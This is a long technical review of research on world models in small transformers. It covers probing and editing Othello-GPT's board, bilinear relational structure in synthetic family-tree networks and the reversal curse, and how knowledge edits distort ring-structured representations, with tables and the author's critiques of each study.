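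Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square a player can move to. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained one. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 percent.

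Li and colleagues looked for a board inside Othello-GPT by training a probe for each square to predict, from the network's internal state, whether the square was black, white or empty. Small two-layer networks used as probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at Othello-GPT's best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, so Othello-GPT seemed to encode the board in a complicated way.

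Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and it encodes each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction represents black throughout a game. Linear probes that used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate.

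### Flipping one disc

Suppose A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold opposing discs, and D4 holds one of the player's own. A move to A4 is legal because it would trap B4 and C4. If D4 becomes an opposing disc and E4 is empty, this line no longer makes A4 legal. If C4 changes colour instead, A4 stays legal because the move would still trap B4. A good edit to the internal board has to produce the correct legal moves in both cases.

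Li and colleagues ran the network on part of a game, chose one disc, and adjusted the internal state at the last move until the probe read the other colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the internal state, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth to the eighth. To score the result, they took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. The error count is the number of illegal moves in that list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. This count therefore covers both propagation and locality, at least for the next move.

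Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustment with one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the linear probe's direction for the desired state of the square. They also tried erasing discs. Each row of the table gives the average over 1,000 cases.

| Edit | Source | Errors after the edit | Errors with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in legal play | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 |
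| Flip a disc, board unreachable in legal play | Li and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc by vector addition | Nanda and colleagues | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by vector addition | Nanda and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The two lists of moves have the same length, so each illegal move included displaces a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least about 94 percent of cases had none. The result on unreachable boards is more impressive because no game in the training data could have led to them.

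### Why one layer is not enough

A transformer keeps a separate internal state for each move, and each layer adds its output to that state. The edit changes only the state at the last move, but attention heads in the next layer bring in information from the states at earlier moves, which still match the old board. In one example from Li and colleagues, an edit at the fifth layer flipped C4, but the probe at the sixth layer showed the original colour again. The network stopped restoring the original colour after further edits at later layers.

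In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues compare the running sum to scratch paper on which several layers write and read the board. Editing at one layer had some effect, and they suggest that changing that layer's states at every move might work better. Nanda and colleagues also mention that later layers may compensate for disturbances in general.

Whether an edit works also depends on the layer. The earliest layers don't yet hold a reliable board. In the last layers, an edit changes what the probe reads, but too little computation remains to change the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that this worked mostly in the middle layers. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there, so a layer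 where probes are accurate may still be a poor one to edit.

The restored disc resembles the superficial edits that Xie and colleagues found in language models, where attention heads brought back the old answer. Othello-GPT has a separate direction for each square's state, but it keeps more than one copy of the board.

### Why the legal moves follow

The edits work because later layers compute the legal moves from the internal board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each feed-forward neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variation in the neuron's activity. Some of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal.

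Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that matched one such line. For squares away from the centre, a move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that line made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different line did. This is decent evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

A flat store would need a separate entry for "A4 is legal", which an editor could forget to update. The network here works out whether A4 is legal from the squares during each run, so changing D4 can change the answer. But a readable board doesn't guarantee that edits will affect a network's moves. Hazineh and colleagues also trained a one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing that board did not steer its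 moves, so the network apparently didn't use the board to choose them.

### How separate the squares are

One internal state represents all 64 squares, so editing one square could disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the probe's reading of other squares, but this didn't clearly reduce errors. That would make sense if the squares were already represented fairly separately, although the error count only includes disturbances that affect the next move.

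Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts that recombine. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three possible contents, and it reads the board as a sum of products:

B = Σₛ rₛ f_c(s)ᵀ

where c(s) is the content of square s. Changing a square means replacing one term, so ΔB = rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ, and changes to several squares simply add up. With 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the contents, the probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many parameters as separate linear probes. Edits to several squares at once produced close to zero errors.

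This looks like a compositional state, but Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test case, so the result shows only that a suitable strength exists, which may differ between cases. They also don't claim that the network uses this form, and ordinary linear edits added up just as well. The 64 square vectors can't all be at right angles in 52 dimensions, and neighbouring squares tended to have similar vectors. If the network's own code resembles the probe's, good edits don't require perfect separation between squares.

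The board representation also carries over between games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of Othello variants. Edits using a probe trained on one game worked nearly as well on the other, even when the two games had different rules for legal moves and captures. The network apparently reuses much the same representation of a square in both games, and such reuse is one of the meanings of "compositional" given in the first section.

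### Shortcuts, and the squares that tests leave out

Othello-GPT does not always use a complete board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when they required only the squares that make the moves legal to be correct. Late in a game most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best early in games, and suggested that the network may rely on surface statistics later.

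Even so, when Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions after move 30, they found an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 with no edit. The two results are compatible because Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited several. The late-game network probably has both shortcuts and a board computation, and a strong enough edit to the board still determines the final answer.

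The model also computes its internal board partly from local rules. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found in earlier work, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule ignores who owned those discs. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move captures nothing along that line and C4 keeps its colour, so other neurons have to correct the mistake. Such a rule is much narrower than a general procedure for capturing discs, but later layers can still use the finished board.

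A more serious problem is that the network may track squares poorly when they don't affect the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes newer evidence that the network's world model is fragile, especially for different boards with the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network trained on moves and then fine-tuned to output the board often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. The intervention tests barely check for this weakness, because they alter the board in ways that change the legal moves. They show that edits work on squares that affect the next move, but give much less evidence about a square that won't matter until ten moves later.

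In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were 2.8 to 6.2 percent. Yuan and Søgaard then aligned the models' internal states and found similarities of 73 to 97 percent between pairs of models trained on synthetic games, which they took as strong evidence for a shared internal board.

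That conclusion is a bit strong. The models in the comparison had been trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time, so what they shared can't have been a reliable account of the game. Yuan and Søgaard also made no interventions, so their work replicates the learning of legal moves across model families but not the editing result. Chawla and colleagues provide a better replication of that result, although all their networks had the same eight-layer design.

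### What a lasting edit would have to change

When the network runs again on the same moves, it rebuilds the original board, with the edited disc back to its old colour. That is appropriate because a disc's colour is a temporary state of one game. Othello-GPT's closest equivalents to a lasting fact are the rules and the starting position.

Chawla and colleagues came closest to changing a rule. One of their networks had learned both standard Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 selects between the two games. On openings that fit both, the network gave moves legal only in standard Othello 48 percent of the probability it gave to all moves legal in just one game. Steering the circuit raised this to 68 percent or lowered it to 1 percent. But the weights already held both sets of rules, and the steering only chose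 between them for one run. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish three kinds of rule violation, including playing on an occupied square and playing out of turn, but detecting a violation does not show that the rule can be rewritten.

Editing the starting position would be a cleaner test. The four centre discs never appear in the lists of moves, so anything the network has learned about them must be in its weights. An editor could try to change the colour of one of these discs permanently, and the rules would then determine every later board and legal move. None of these experiments includes such an edit, or compares Othello-GPT with an equally accurate network that has entangled representations of the squares. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the success comes from representing squares separately and how much from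 computing moves from the board.

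## A synthetic family tree: relational structure and consistent edits

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports lasting edits and a comparison between networks, both of which the Othello work lacks. The researchers trained 27 networks of the same design on the same invented families. Some learned an encoding in which relations can be inverted and chained, while others only memorised the facts. The researchers then changed the weights to give a woman a new husband. Both kinds of network named him correctly, but almost all the networks that also updated the rest of the family had the relational structure. This is the most direct evidence that a network's structure affects whether edits propagate. Its main weakness is that the structure appeared together with the ability to answer reversed questions, so either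 could be the cause.

### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned a model on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When prompted with the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

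Edits have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made edits such as turning Paris into the capital of England, then asked for the capital of England. Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer 98.45 percent of the time in the direction of the edit and 0.88 percent of the time in reverse. An editor that puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights reached 51.78 percent in reverse. As in RippleEdits, the model used a fact much better when it was in the input than when it was in the weights.

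### A thousand families, 27 networks

Each family in the experiment has ten members, including three couples who each have one son and one daughter. The youngest couple is the son of one older couple and the daughter of the other. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family. These facts appear in the training text as bare sentences like "Jacob Scott Wall son Dalton Scott Wall", where "Scott Wall" is the family name that all ten members share.

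The text contains all 36 facts for 500 families. For the other 500, it leaves out the 12 facts that state someone's father or mother, and the network is tested on those. For example, the network is trained on the fact that Jacob's son is Dalton, but never on a sentence that starts with Dalton and ends with Jacob. To name Dalton's father, it has to apply the relationship between parents and children shown in the complete families.

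The networks are transformers with 12 layers and 206 million weights. Kim and colleagues trained them with nine values of weight decay from 0 to 6, using three random seeds for each. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, which tends to discourage memorising.

All 27 networks learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, they did badly on the withheld facts. At higher values, networks with the same weight decay could end up nearly perfect or fail, depending on the seed. Kim and colleagues then compared networks that got less than 40 percent of the withheld facts right with those that got more than 98 percent. Each family has only three fathers and three mothers, so a network that ignored the child's first name could still get a third of the answers right. A score of 40 percent is not much better than that.

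### Three formulas for a relation

Kim and colleagues fitted three probes to find out how the networks encoded relations. In the table, s is the network's internal state at the end of the subject's name, and o is its state at the end of the object's name. The linear probe instead predicts o′, the final-layer state just before the object's name.

| Probe | Formula for relation r | What it assumes |
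|---|---|---|
| Linear | o′ ≈ W s + b | A matrix and a fixed shift turn the subject's state into the state that produces the answer |
| Translational | o ≈ s + v | The same step leads from every subject to its object |
| Bilinear | score = sᵀM o | A matrix scores each pair of people, near 1 if the fact is true and near 0 if it is false |

The matrix W comes from the network's derivatives, averaged over ten examples, and v is the average difference between object and subject. For the bilinear probe, a regression fits M to all pairs among the 1,250 people in 125 families. Kim and colleagues tested the probes on 125 other families.

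In the networks that passed the test, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95 percent in layers 6 to 9. The other two probes stayed near or below one third, the accuracy expected from guessing among the three candidates in a family. Translation worked only for husbands and wives. It can't represent fathers exactly, because adding the same vector to two siblings' vectors gives the same father only if the siblings' vectors are identical. In the networks that failed the test, no probe found a consistent structure, though a few of these networks encoded single relations linearly.

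The comparison between probes is a little uneven because M contains about 800,000 numbers for each relation and v only 896, which lets the bilinear probe fit far more patterns. But it had to work on families it had not seen, and it failed on the other networks, so flexibility alone can't explain its success. It is less certain that the networks themselves compute anything like sᵀM o. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a bilinear probe reached 81.1 percent on a model that the paper mainly explains by adding a single direction. A good score shows that the relation can be read from the states with a matrix, but other forms might fit as well.

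### A transpose and a product

In the bilinear form, ordinary matrix operations on M correspond to reasoning about relations. For example, we can represent Ann, her husband Ben and their son Cal by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix for a relation then has a 1 in the subject's row and the object's column. Each cell below shows one row of a matrix, with columns in the order Ann, Ben, Cal.

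| Subject | M_husband | M_husbandᵀ | M_mother | M_mother M_husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Ben | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Cal | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |

Transposing the husband matrix swaps rows and columns, which puts the 1 in Ben's row under Ann. That is the fact that Ben's wife is Ann. Multiplying the mother matrix by the husband matrix follows Cal to Ann and Ann to Ben, so the product says that Cal's father is Ben. The order matters, since the husband matrix times the mother matrix is zero here. (Kim and colleagues write the factors in that other order, presumably just a difference in notation, because their tests came out well.)

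Suppose Ann's husband becomes Dan, a fourth person. This edit requires moving only one 1 in the husband matrix. The transpose then gives Ann as Dan's wife, and the product gives Dan as Cal's father. The edit works like the one to the factored store in the Lyon example.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their fitted matrices obey this algebra. They tried four products, such as multiplying the matrices for mother and husband to get the one for father, and four transposes. In the networks that passed the test, both operations gave accurate results, again mainly in layers 6 to 9. In the other networks, both did poorly. The transposes covered only spouses and siblings. None of the eight relations is the inverse of "father", because a father's child may be a son or a daughter. The evidence for parents therefore comes from the products.

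### A new husband

Kim and colleagues made 50 edits to each network, one at a time, and each edit replaced a woman's husband with another member of her family. They used ordinary fine-tuning on the one new sentence, changing only the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Five other answers should follow from each edit: the new husband's wife, his son and daughter, and the father of each child.

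Almost all the edits succeeded on the direct question in both kinds of network. The networks with bilinear structure also did well on the entailed facts, while the others failed on almost all of them. In a linear fit across the networks, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the best propagation (R² = 0.939). So not every transformer trained on artificial facts propagates edits as poorly as the small language model that Hase and colleagues tested, where propagation was 1 percent.

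Locality was also better in the networks with bilinear structure. Relational structure alone doesn't explain this, since it doesn't guarantee that unrelated facts stay separate. Perhaps weight decay or successful generalisation also reduced the overlap between families. The probes don't show whether different people or relations occupy separate subspaces, so the experiment is better evidence about relational structure than about factored representations.

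The list of entailed facts is open to some dispute, even in this small world. A child's father is always the mother's husband in the training data, so it's reasonable to require the father to change when the husband does. But the new husband comes from the same family. An appendix calls him female, apparently by mistake. If he is one of the other four men, he may already have a wife, as two of them do. For a woman in the youngest couple, the four are her father, her brother, her father-in-law and her son. The locality score excludes every fact that involves the new husband, which avoids the problem of his having two wives. As described, though, it doesn't exclude facts about the old husband, so it may count a network as correct for answering that he is still married to the woman. Both kinds of network were tested on the same questions, so these oddities probably don't explain the difference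 between them.

### Why the early layers worked best

Propagation was highest when Kim and colleagues edited layers 1 to 4, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. They attribute this to the early layers forming the representation and the middle layers already using it. An edit to an early layer can change everything computed from that layer's output. An edit to layer 10 comes after most of that computation and may replace only the answer to one question. Edits to the last layers of Othello-GPT also came too late.

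This explanation leaves a gap. The algebra does show why a fact and its inverse could change together, because they have the same score:

sᵀM_husband o = oᵀM_husbandᵀ s

Any change to Ann's vector that makes Dan a better match as her husband makes her an equally good match as his wife. But a question about Dan's wife names only Dan, so the network doesn't compute an internal state for Ann's name. The edit must somehow also affect how the network processes Dan's name. The family name might connect the two, since it appears in every question about the family. Kim and colleagues suspect that particular attention heads compute the relations. They suggest intervening on those heads, which could show how the edit spreads.

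### Structure, or something that came with it

Kim and colleagues varied the weight decay and the random seed, and some of the networks developed the bilinear structure. They did not add or remove the structure directly. Weight decay alone can't explain the better edits, because networks with the same weight decay turned out differently. The ability to infer reversed facts is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the networks with the structure also had this ability, and some other mechanism behind it may have made their edits propagate.

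A model can apparently answer reversed questions without storing a fact and its reverse together. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks, so that they sometimes had to predict A from B. On three sets of facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost nothing to between 16.7 and 100 percent. Accuracy fell back to zero if A was never among the blanks. Inside the models, however, a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear probe often could not distinguish whether a step led from a fact to its own reverse or to a different fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, though they can't exclude a nonlinear link. Editing these models would be a good test of the claim about structure. If the reverse of an edited fact stayed unchanged,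 the ability to answer reversed questions would not be enough for edits to propagate.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a different method, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet adding them raised the accuracy of a pretrained model with a billion weights on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent. The researchers attribute the effect to gradient descent's tendency to find weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values).

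A simplified case with one couple illustrates this. The matrix has a row and a column each for Alice and Bob, and x is the strength of the reverse link. Without the added sentences, only the forward link has to be 1. The nuclear norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the network doesn't learn the reverse link. The added sentences also require each person's link to themselves to be 1. For x between 0 and 1, the norm becomes √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x = 1, so the network learns the reverse link without being trained on it. Weight decay on two matrices that are multiplied together also favours a small nuclear norm, so it may have helped Kim and colleagues' networks for a related reason, but this is a guess.

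A more direct test would build a different structure into the network and then edit it. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) takes the first step but does not test edits. It attributes the curse to entangled and inconsistent representations of entities, and reports that reversal improves when the network predicts whole concepts and has special memory layers.

A rival account ties the curse to the order of the names rather than to missing relational knowledge. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on sentences like "A is the father of B" and then asked for the son of A. Answering requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but the names come in the same order as in training. Under the right conditions the models were more than 95 percent accurate. They did far worse when the question reversed the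 order of the names, even for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. A model can therefore know a relation and still fail a reversed question, so such failures are weak evidence that relational structure is missing. These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, whose networks also failed at the weight decay Zhu and colleagues used, 0.1. Kim and colleagues also used probes to look for the structure directly instead of inferring its absence from wrong answers.

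Kim and colleagues' networks seem to fall mostly into two groups, so the R² of 0.939 may only reflect the difference between those groups. Suppose half the networks score around 30 percent on both the probe and propagation, and the other half around 90 percent, with a random scatter of 5 points on each measure. R² is then about 0.95, even if probe scores don't predict propagation within either half. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a small increase in bilinear structure improves propagation. Both measures also take the best of 12 layers, and someone editing a new network would not know in advance which layer that is.

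### What small weight changes can guarantee

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask mathematically what structure a network needs for edits to propagate. After a small change Δθ to the weights, the network's score for a fact q changes by approximately

Δs(q) ≈ φ_q · Δθ

where φ_q is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that score fastest. For a fact and its inverse to rise together whatever the change, their gradients must be equal. For a fact to fall whenever its negation rises, their gradients must be opposite. Chang and colleagues prove that a network can meet the requirement for negation, and still change unrelated facts independently, only if its gradients are built from separate factors for the pair of entities and for the relation. The requirement for inverses then restricts how those factors encode the order of the entities.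 This supports the idea that separate, recombinable parts help with editing, but the parts here are parts of gradients, whereas Kim and colleagues probed activations.

Chained facts are difficult to edit consistently because the edit has to pass through an "and". For example, Cal's father is Dan if Cal's mother is Ann and Ann's husband is Dan. Chang and colleagues assume that the gradient of "p and q" is a function F of the two separate gradients, and that F is linear in each. Let u be the gradient of p. Since "p and p" means p, F(u, u) = u. Since "not p and not p" means not p, whose gradient is −u, F(−u, −u) = −u. But if F is linear in each input, the minus signs cancel and F(−u, −u) = u. Both can be true only if u = 0, and then no small weight change affects p.

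Kim and colleagues' networks did update the fathers, which are chained facts. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that covers every small change. A particular edit can still work, and Chang and colleagues say that nonlinear effects or a restricted set of changes might make propagation possible. In current language models, they measured a cosine of about 0.85 between the gradients of a fact and its negation, while the theory requires −1. An edit that makes a statement more likely will therefore often make its denial more likely too.

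### A small, closed world

Every family has the same shape, so the results may look more general than they are. The probes' matrices worked on new families, so they must depend on something families share, presumably each person's place in the tree, rather than on particular people. There are only ten places, so a network could learn once that the person in one place is the father of those in two others, and apply that to all 1,000 families. This is a real relational structure, but it fits one fixed tree. Families of different sizes, or with remarriages, would be a harder test. The training text was also unusually favourable, because it contained only family facts, kept each family's facts together, and presented them in 1,000 different orders.

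Kim and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They trained every network from scratch on clean artificial data, and they don't know whether large pretrained models contain similar structures. They doubt that such models encode all their knowledge in one way. For example, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that relations are linearly readable in five pretrained models, whereas the linear probe mostly failed on the synthetic families. Kim and colleagues also warn that an edit can propagate only if it leaves the structure intact, since Nishi and colleagues found that edits can break the geometry a network relies on.

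## A ring-shaped world: edits that break the structure they rely on

Nishi and colleagues trained a small network on facts about entities arranged in rings. The network learned the rings well enough to infer relations that its training data never stated directly, much as the best family-tree networks did. But changing one fact could make it wrong about most of the others, including facts about rings the edit didn't involve. Relational structure therefore doesn't guarantee good locality. The experiment is much weaker evidence about propagation, because it doesn't separately score the consequences of an edit and most of its edits contradict the rest of the ring.

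### Three orders for the same entities

The world contains 2,048 entities arranged in a ring in three different orders. For each order, eight relations give the entity one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. This makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts in total. The orders are independent, so an entity's neighbours in one order don't help predict its neighbours in another.

The training data are random walks through these facts. Each sequence has an entity, then one or two relations, then the entity they lead to, and continues from that entity. Many facts come in pairs. For example, if 7 is one place clockwise from 6, then 6 is one place anticlockwise from 7. For each pair, Nishi and colleagues left one fact out of the direct statements with probability two thirds, so it could appear only as part of a two-relation chain. They also held out some chains entirely. The network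 is a transformer with only two layers, and each entity and each relation is a single token.

Before any editing, the network's accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Ring | Facts stated in training | Held-out inverses | Held-out chains of two relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98.3 | 98.2 | 88.2 |
| II | 93.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 |
| III | 99.4 | 99.4 | 93.5 |

The network did as well on the held-out inverses as on the facts it had seen, so it had no reversal curse here. It could also chain relations, though less reliably.

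Nishi and colleagues held the relation fixed and recorded the output of the model's second attention layer for each entity. They projected these vectors into three dimensions with Isomap, a method that preserves distances along a curved surface. The vectors formed a closed loop, with the entities in the same order as on their ring. The loop appeared only at the position of the relation token, which makes sense because that token determines which ring the question is about. The model's internal states for questions about different rings also formed separate clusters.

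### Measuring a distorted map

Representation shattering is the name that Nishi and colleagues give to the distortion of this geometry by an edit. They measure it by comparing the distances between entities before and after:

R(D\*) = ‖D\* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

Here D₀ is a table of the distances between every pair of entities in the unedited network, and D\* is the same table after the edit. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

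Suppose there are only three entities, at A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4). The distances are 3, 4 and 5, and each appears twice in the table, so ‖D₀‖ = √(2 × (9 + 16 + 25)) = 10. An edit moves C to (3, 4). The distance from A to C rises from 4 to 5, the distance from B to C falls from 5 to 4, and A and B stay 3 apart. The norm of the difference is √(2 × (1 + 1)) = 2, so R(D\*) = 0.2.

The new triangle has the same three side lengths as the old one, but A and B have swapped roles. The measure counts this as distortion by design, since the network has to represent which entity is where. It also counts changes of scale, which may be harmless. R(D\*) would be 1 if all three distances doubled, even though the triangle would keep its shape, and also if all three entities collapsed into a single point, so that the network could no longer distinguish them.

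### What one edit did

Most of the experiments use ROME, which writes one fact into a feed-forward layer by a rank-one change. The edit ring contains the edited fact. The retain ring supplies facts that the editor uses to limit the disturbance. The test ring is used only to check whether unrelated facts survived the edit. Each of the three orders took each role in turn.

A corrective edit replaces a wrong answer the network had learned with the right one. A counterfactual edit replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and its edit distance is how many places apart the two answers are on the ring. Nishi and colleagues made 25 counterfactual edits at each distance from 1 to 4. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average distortion.

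| ROME edit | Stated facts, edit ring | Stated facts, retain ring | Stated facts, test ring | Held-out chains, edit ring | R(D\*), edit ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | −22.0 | −22.6 | −21.8 | −29.6 | – |
| Counterfactual, distance 1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −5.3 | 1.80 |
| Counterfactual, distance 2 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | −73.2 | 21.93 |
| Counterfactual, distance 3 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | −80.4 | 26.22 |
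| Counterfactual, distance 4 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | −80.6 | 27.90 |

After an edit at distance 4, the network got only about 19 percent of the stated facts in the edit ring right. Accuracy on held-out inverses fell by nearly the same amount, with differences below half a point throughout. That fits a network that reads both kinds of answer from the same map. The map lets the network infer facts it has never seen, but damage to it causes errors in those inferences as well as in the stated facts, like the wrongly written link in the factored store of the Lyon example.

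The edit damaged the other two rings as much as the edited one. This is the most important result for the question of separate parts, because the network seemed to distinguish the rings internally, with separate clusters in a later layer. But those clusters don't mean that the rings were stored separately. ROME changed the feed-forward matrix in the first layer, which processes questions about all three rings.

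The values of R(D\*) are hard to interpret because the published tables don't give a unit. If they are plain ratios, as the formula implies, a value of 27.90 means that the typical distance between entities grew at least 27-fold. If they are percentages, the distances changed by about 28 percent. Percentages seem more likely to me, but only because the network's design, nanoGPT, rescales the input to each attention layer, which limits how far the outputs can spread. Comparisons between rows are valid in both cases.

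Across the corrective edits, greater distortion went with a greater loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). The average loss was 22 points, but some edits left both the ring and the accuracy nearly intact and others ruined both. A close link between distortion and accuracy is to be expected, because the network computes its answers from the states whose distances R(D\*) compares. The plots of broken rings are weaker evidence than they seem. To make them easier to read, Nishi and colleagues used the edited network's own answers to decide which entities to plot, so a network that answers wrongly will tend to produce a broken picture. However, their unprocessed plots also show the loops flattening and clumping.

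### Why one changed neighbour doesn't fit

If the entities are numbered by their place in one ring, an edit at distance 1 might make 7, instead of 6, the clockwise neighbour of 5. But 7 is still the clockwise neighbour of 6, so it now has two anticlockwise neighbours, and a ring allows only one. The stored fact still places 7 two places clockwise from 5, but two single steps from 5 now lead to 7 and then 8, so no ring satisfies all these facts.

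Restoring consistency requires a new seating order. One option is to swap 6 and 7, which gives 5, 7, 6, 8. Another is to swap 5 and 6, which gives 4, 6, 5, 7. Each swap changes 30 of the 16,384 facts about the ring, counted across the eight relations. Both make 7 the clockwise neighbour of 5, but the clockwise neighbour of 6 is 8 in the first order and 5 in the second. The edit therefore has no single correct set of consequences, which is the problem that Hase and colleagues raised about Obama and Trudeau. At distances 2, 3 and 4, moving one entity into its new place changes 40, 46 and 48 facts respectively.

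In a tightly constrained world like this one, changing only one fact always creates a contradiction. In the Lyon example, however, the firm's city can change while every other link stays fixed.

But the contradiction can't explain most of the damage. A consistent repair at distance 4 would change 48 facts, about a tenth of one percent of the total, whereas the edited network lost about 38,000. Corrective edits are further evidence, because they bring the network's answers closer to a perfect ring, yet the network still loses 22 points on average.

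Overlapping keys are a more likely cause. The network represents each token in 24 dimensions. If its feed-forward layer is four times as wide, as in nanoGPT's standard design, the keys for 49,152 facts have to share 96 dimensions. By the formula in the first section, an edit disturbs every other answer in proportion to the overlap between their keys and to the gap between the old value and the new one. Moving an answer further round the ring presumably widens that gap. The entities are also crowded. If all 2,048 lay on a perfect circle, neighbours would be about 1/650 of the diameter apart. The network's loop winds through more dimensions than a circle does, but a small shift could still select the wrong neighbour.

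Nishi and colleagues include this kind of overlap in their own explanation. They also argue that changing the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry itself, which would make shattering a cause of the lost accuracy, though they don't claim a formal proof. But a longer edit probably also requires a larger change to the weights. The distortion also isn't proportional to the distance, since it rises twelvefold when the distance doubles from 1 to 2.

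### What the tests leave out

The held-out inverses could show whether an edit propagates. If 7 becomes the clockwise neighbour of 5, the network should give 5 as the anticlockwise neighbour of 7. Nishi and colleagues describe this use of their data, but their tables show only overall accuracy losses and the amount of distortion.

Those averages don't measure propagation. At distance 1, the smallest consistent repair changes 30 of 49,152 facts, or 0.06 percent, so a network that made the repair perfectly would get almost the same average as one that ignored every consequence. The losses measure locality well, since nearly all of the facts should have stayed the same, but they don't show whether any edit changed the few other facts it should have. Testing that for counterfactual edits would first require choosing between the competing repairs.

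### Gentler editors

Nishi and colleagues repeated the experiment with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another locate-then-edit method. The results below are for the edit ring, and changes in accuracy on stated facts are in percentage points.

| Editor | Corrective | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | R(D\*) at distance 2 | R(D\*) at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −22.0 | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.9 | 21.93 | 27.90 |
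| MEMIT | −9.5 | −1.6 | −58.0 | −68.7 | 8.58 | 8.78 |
| AlphaEdit | −6.1 | −1.5 | −54.7 | −63.5 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
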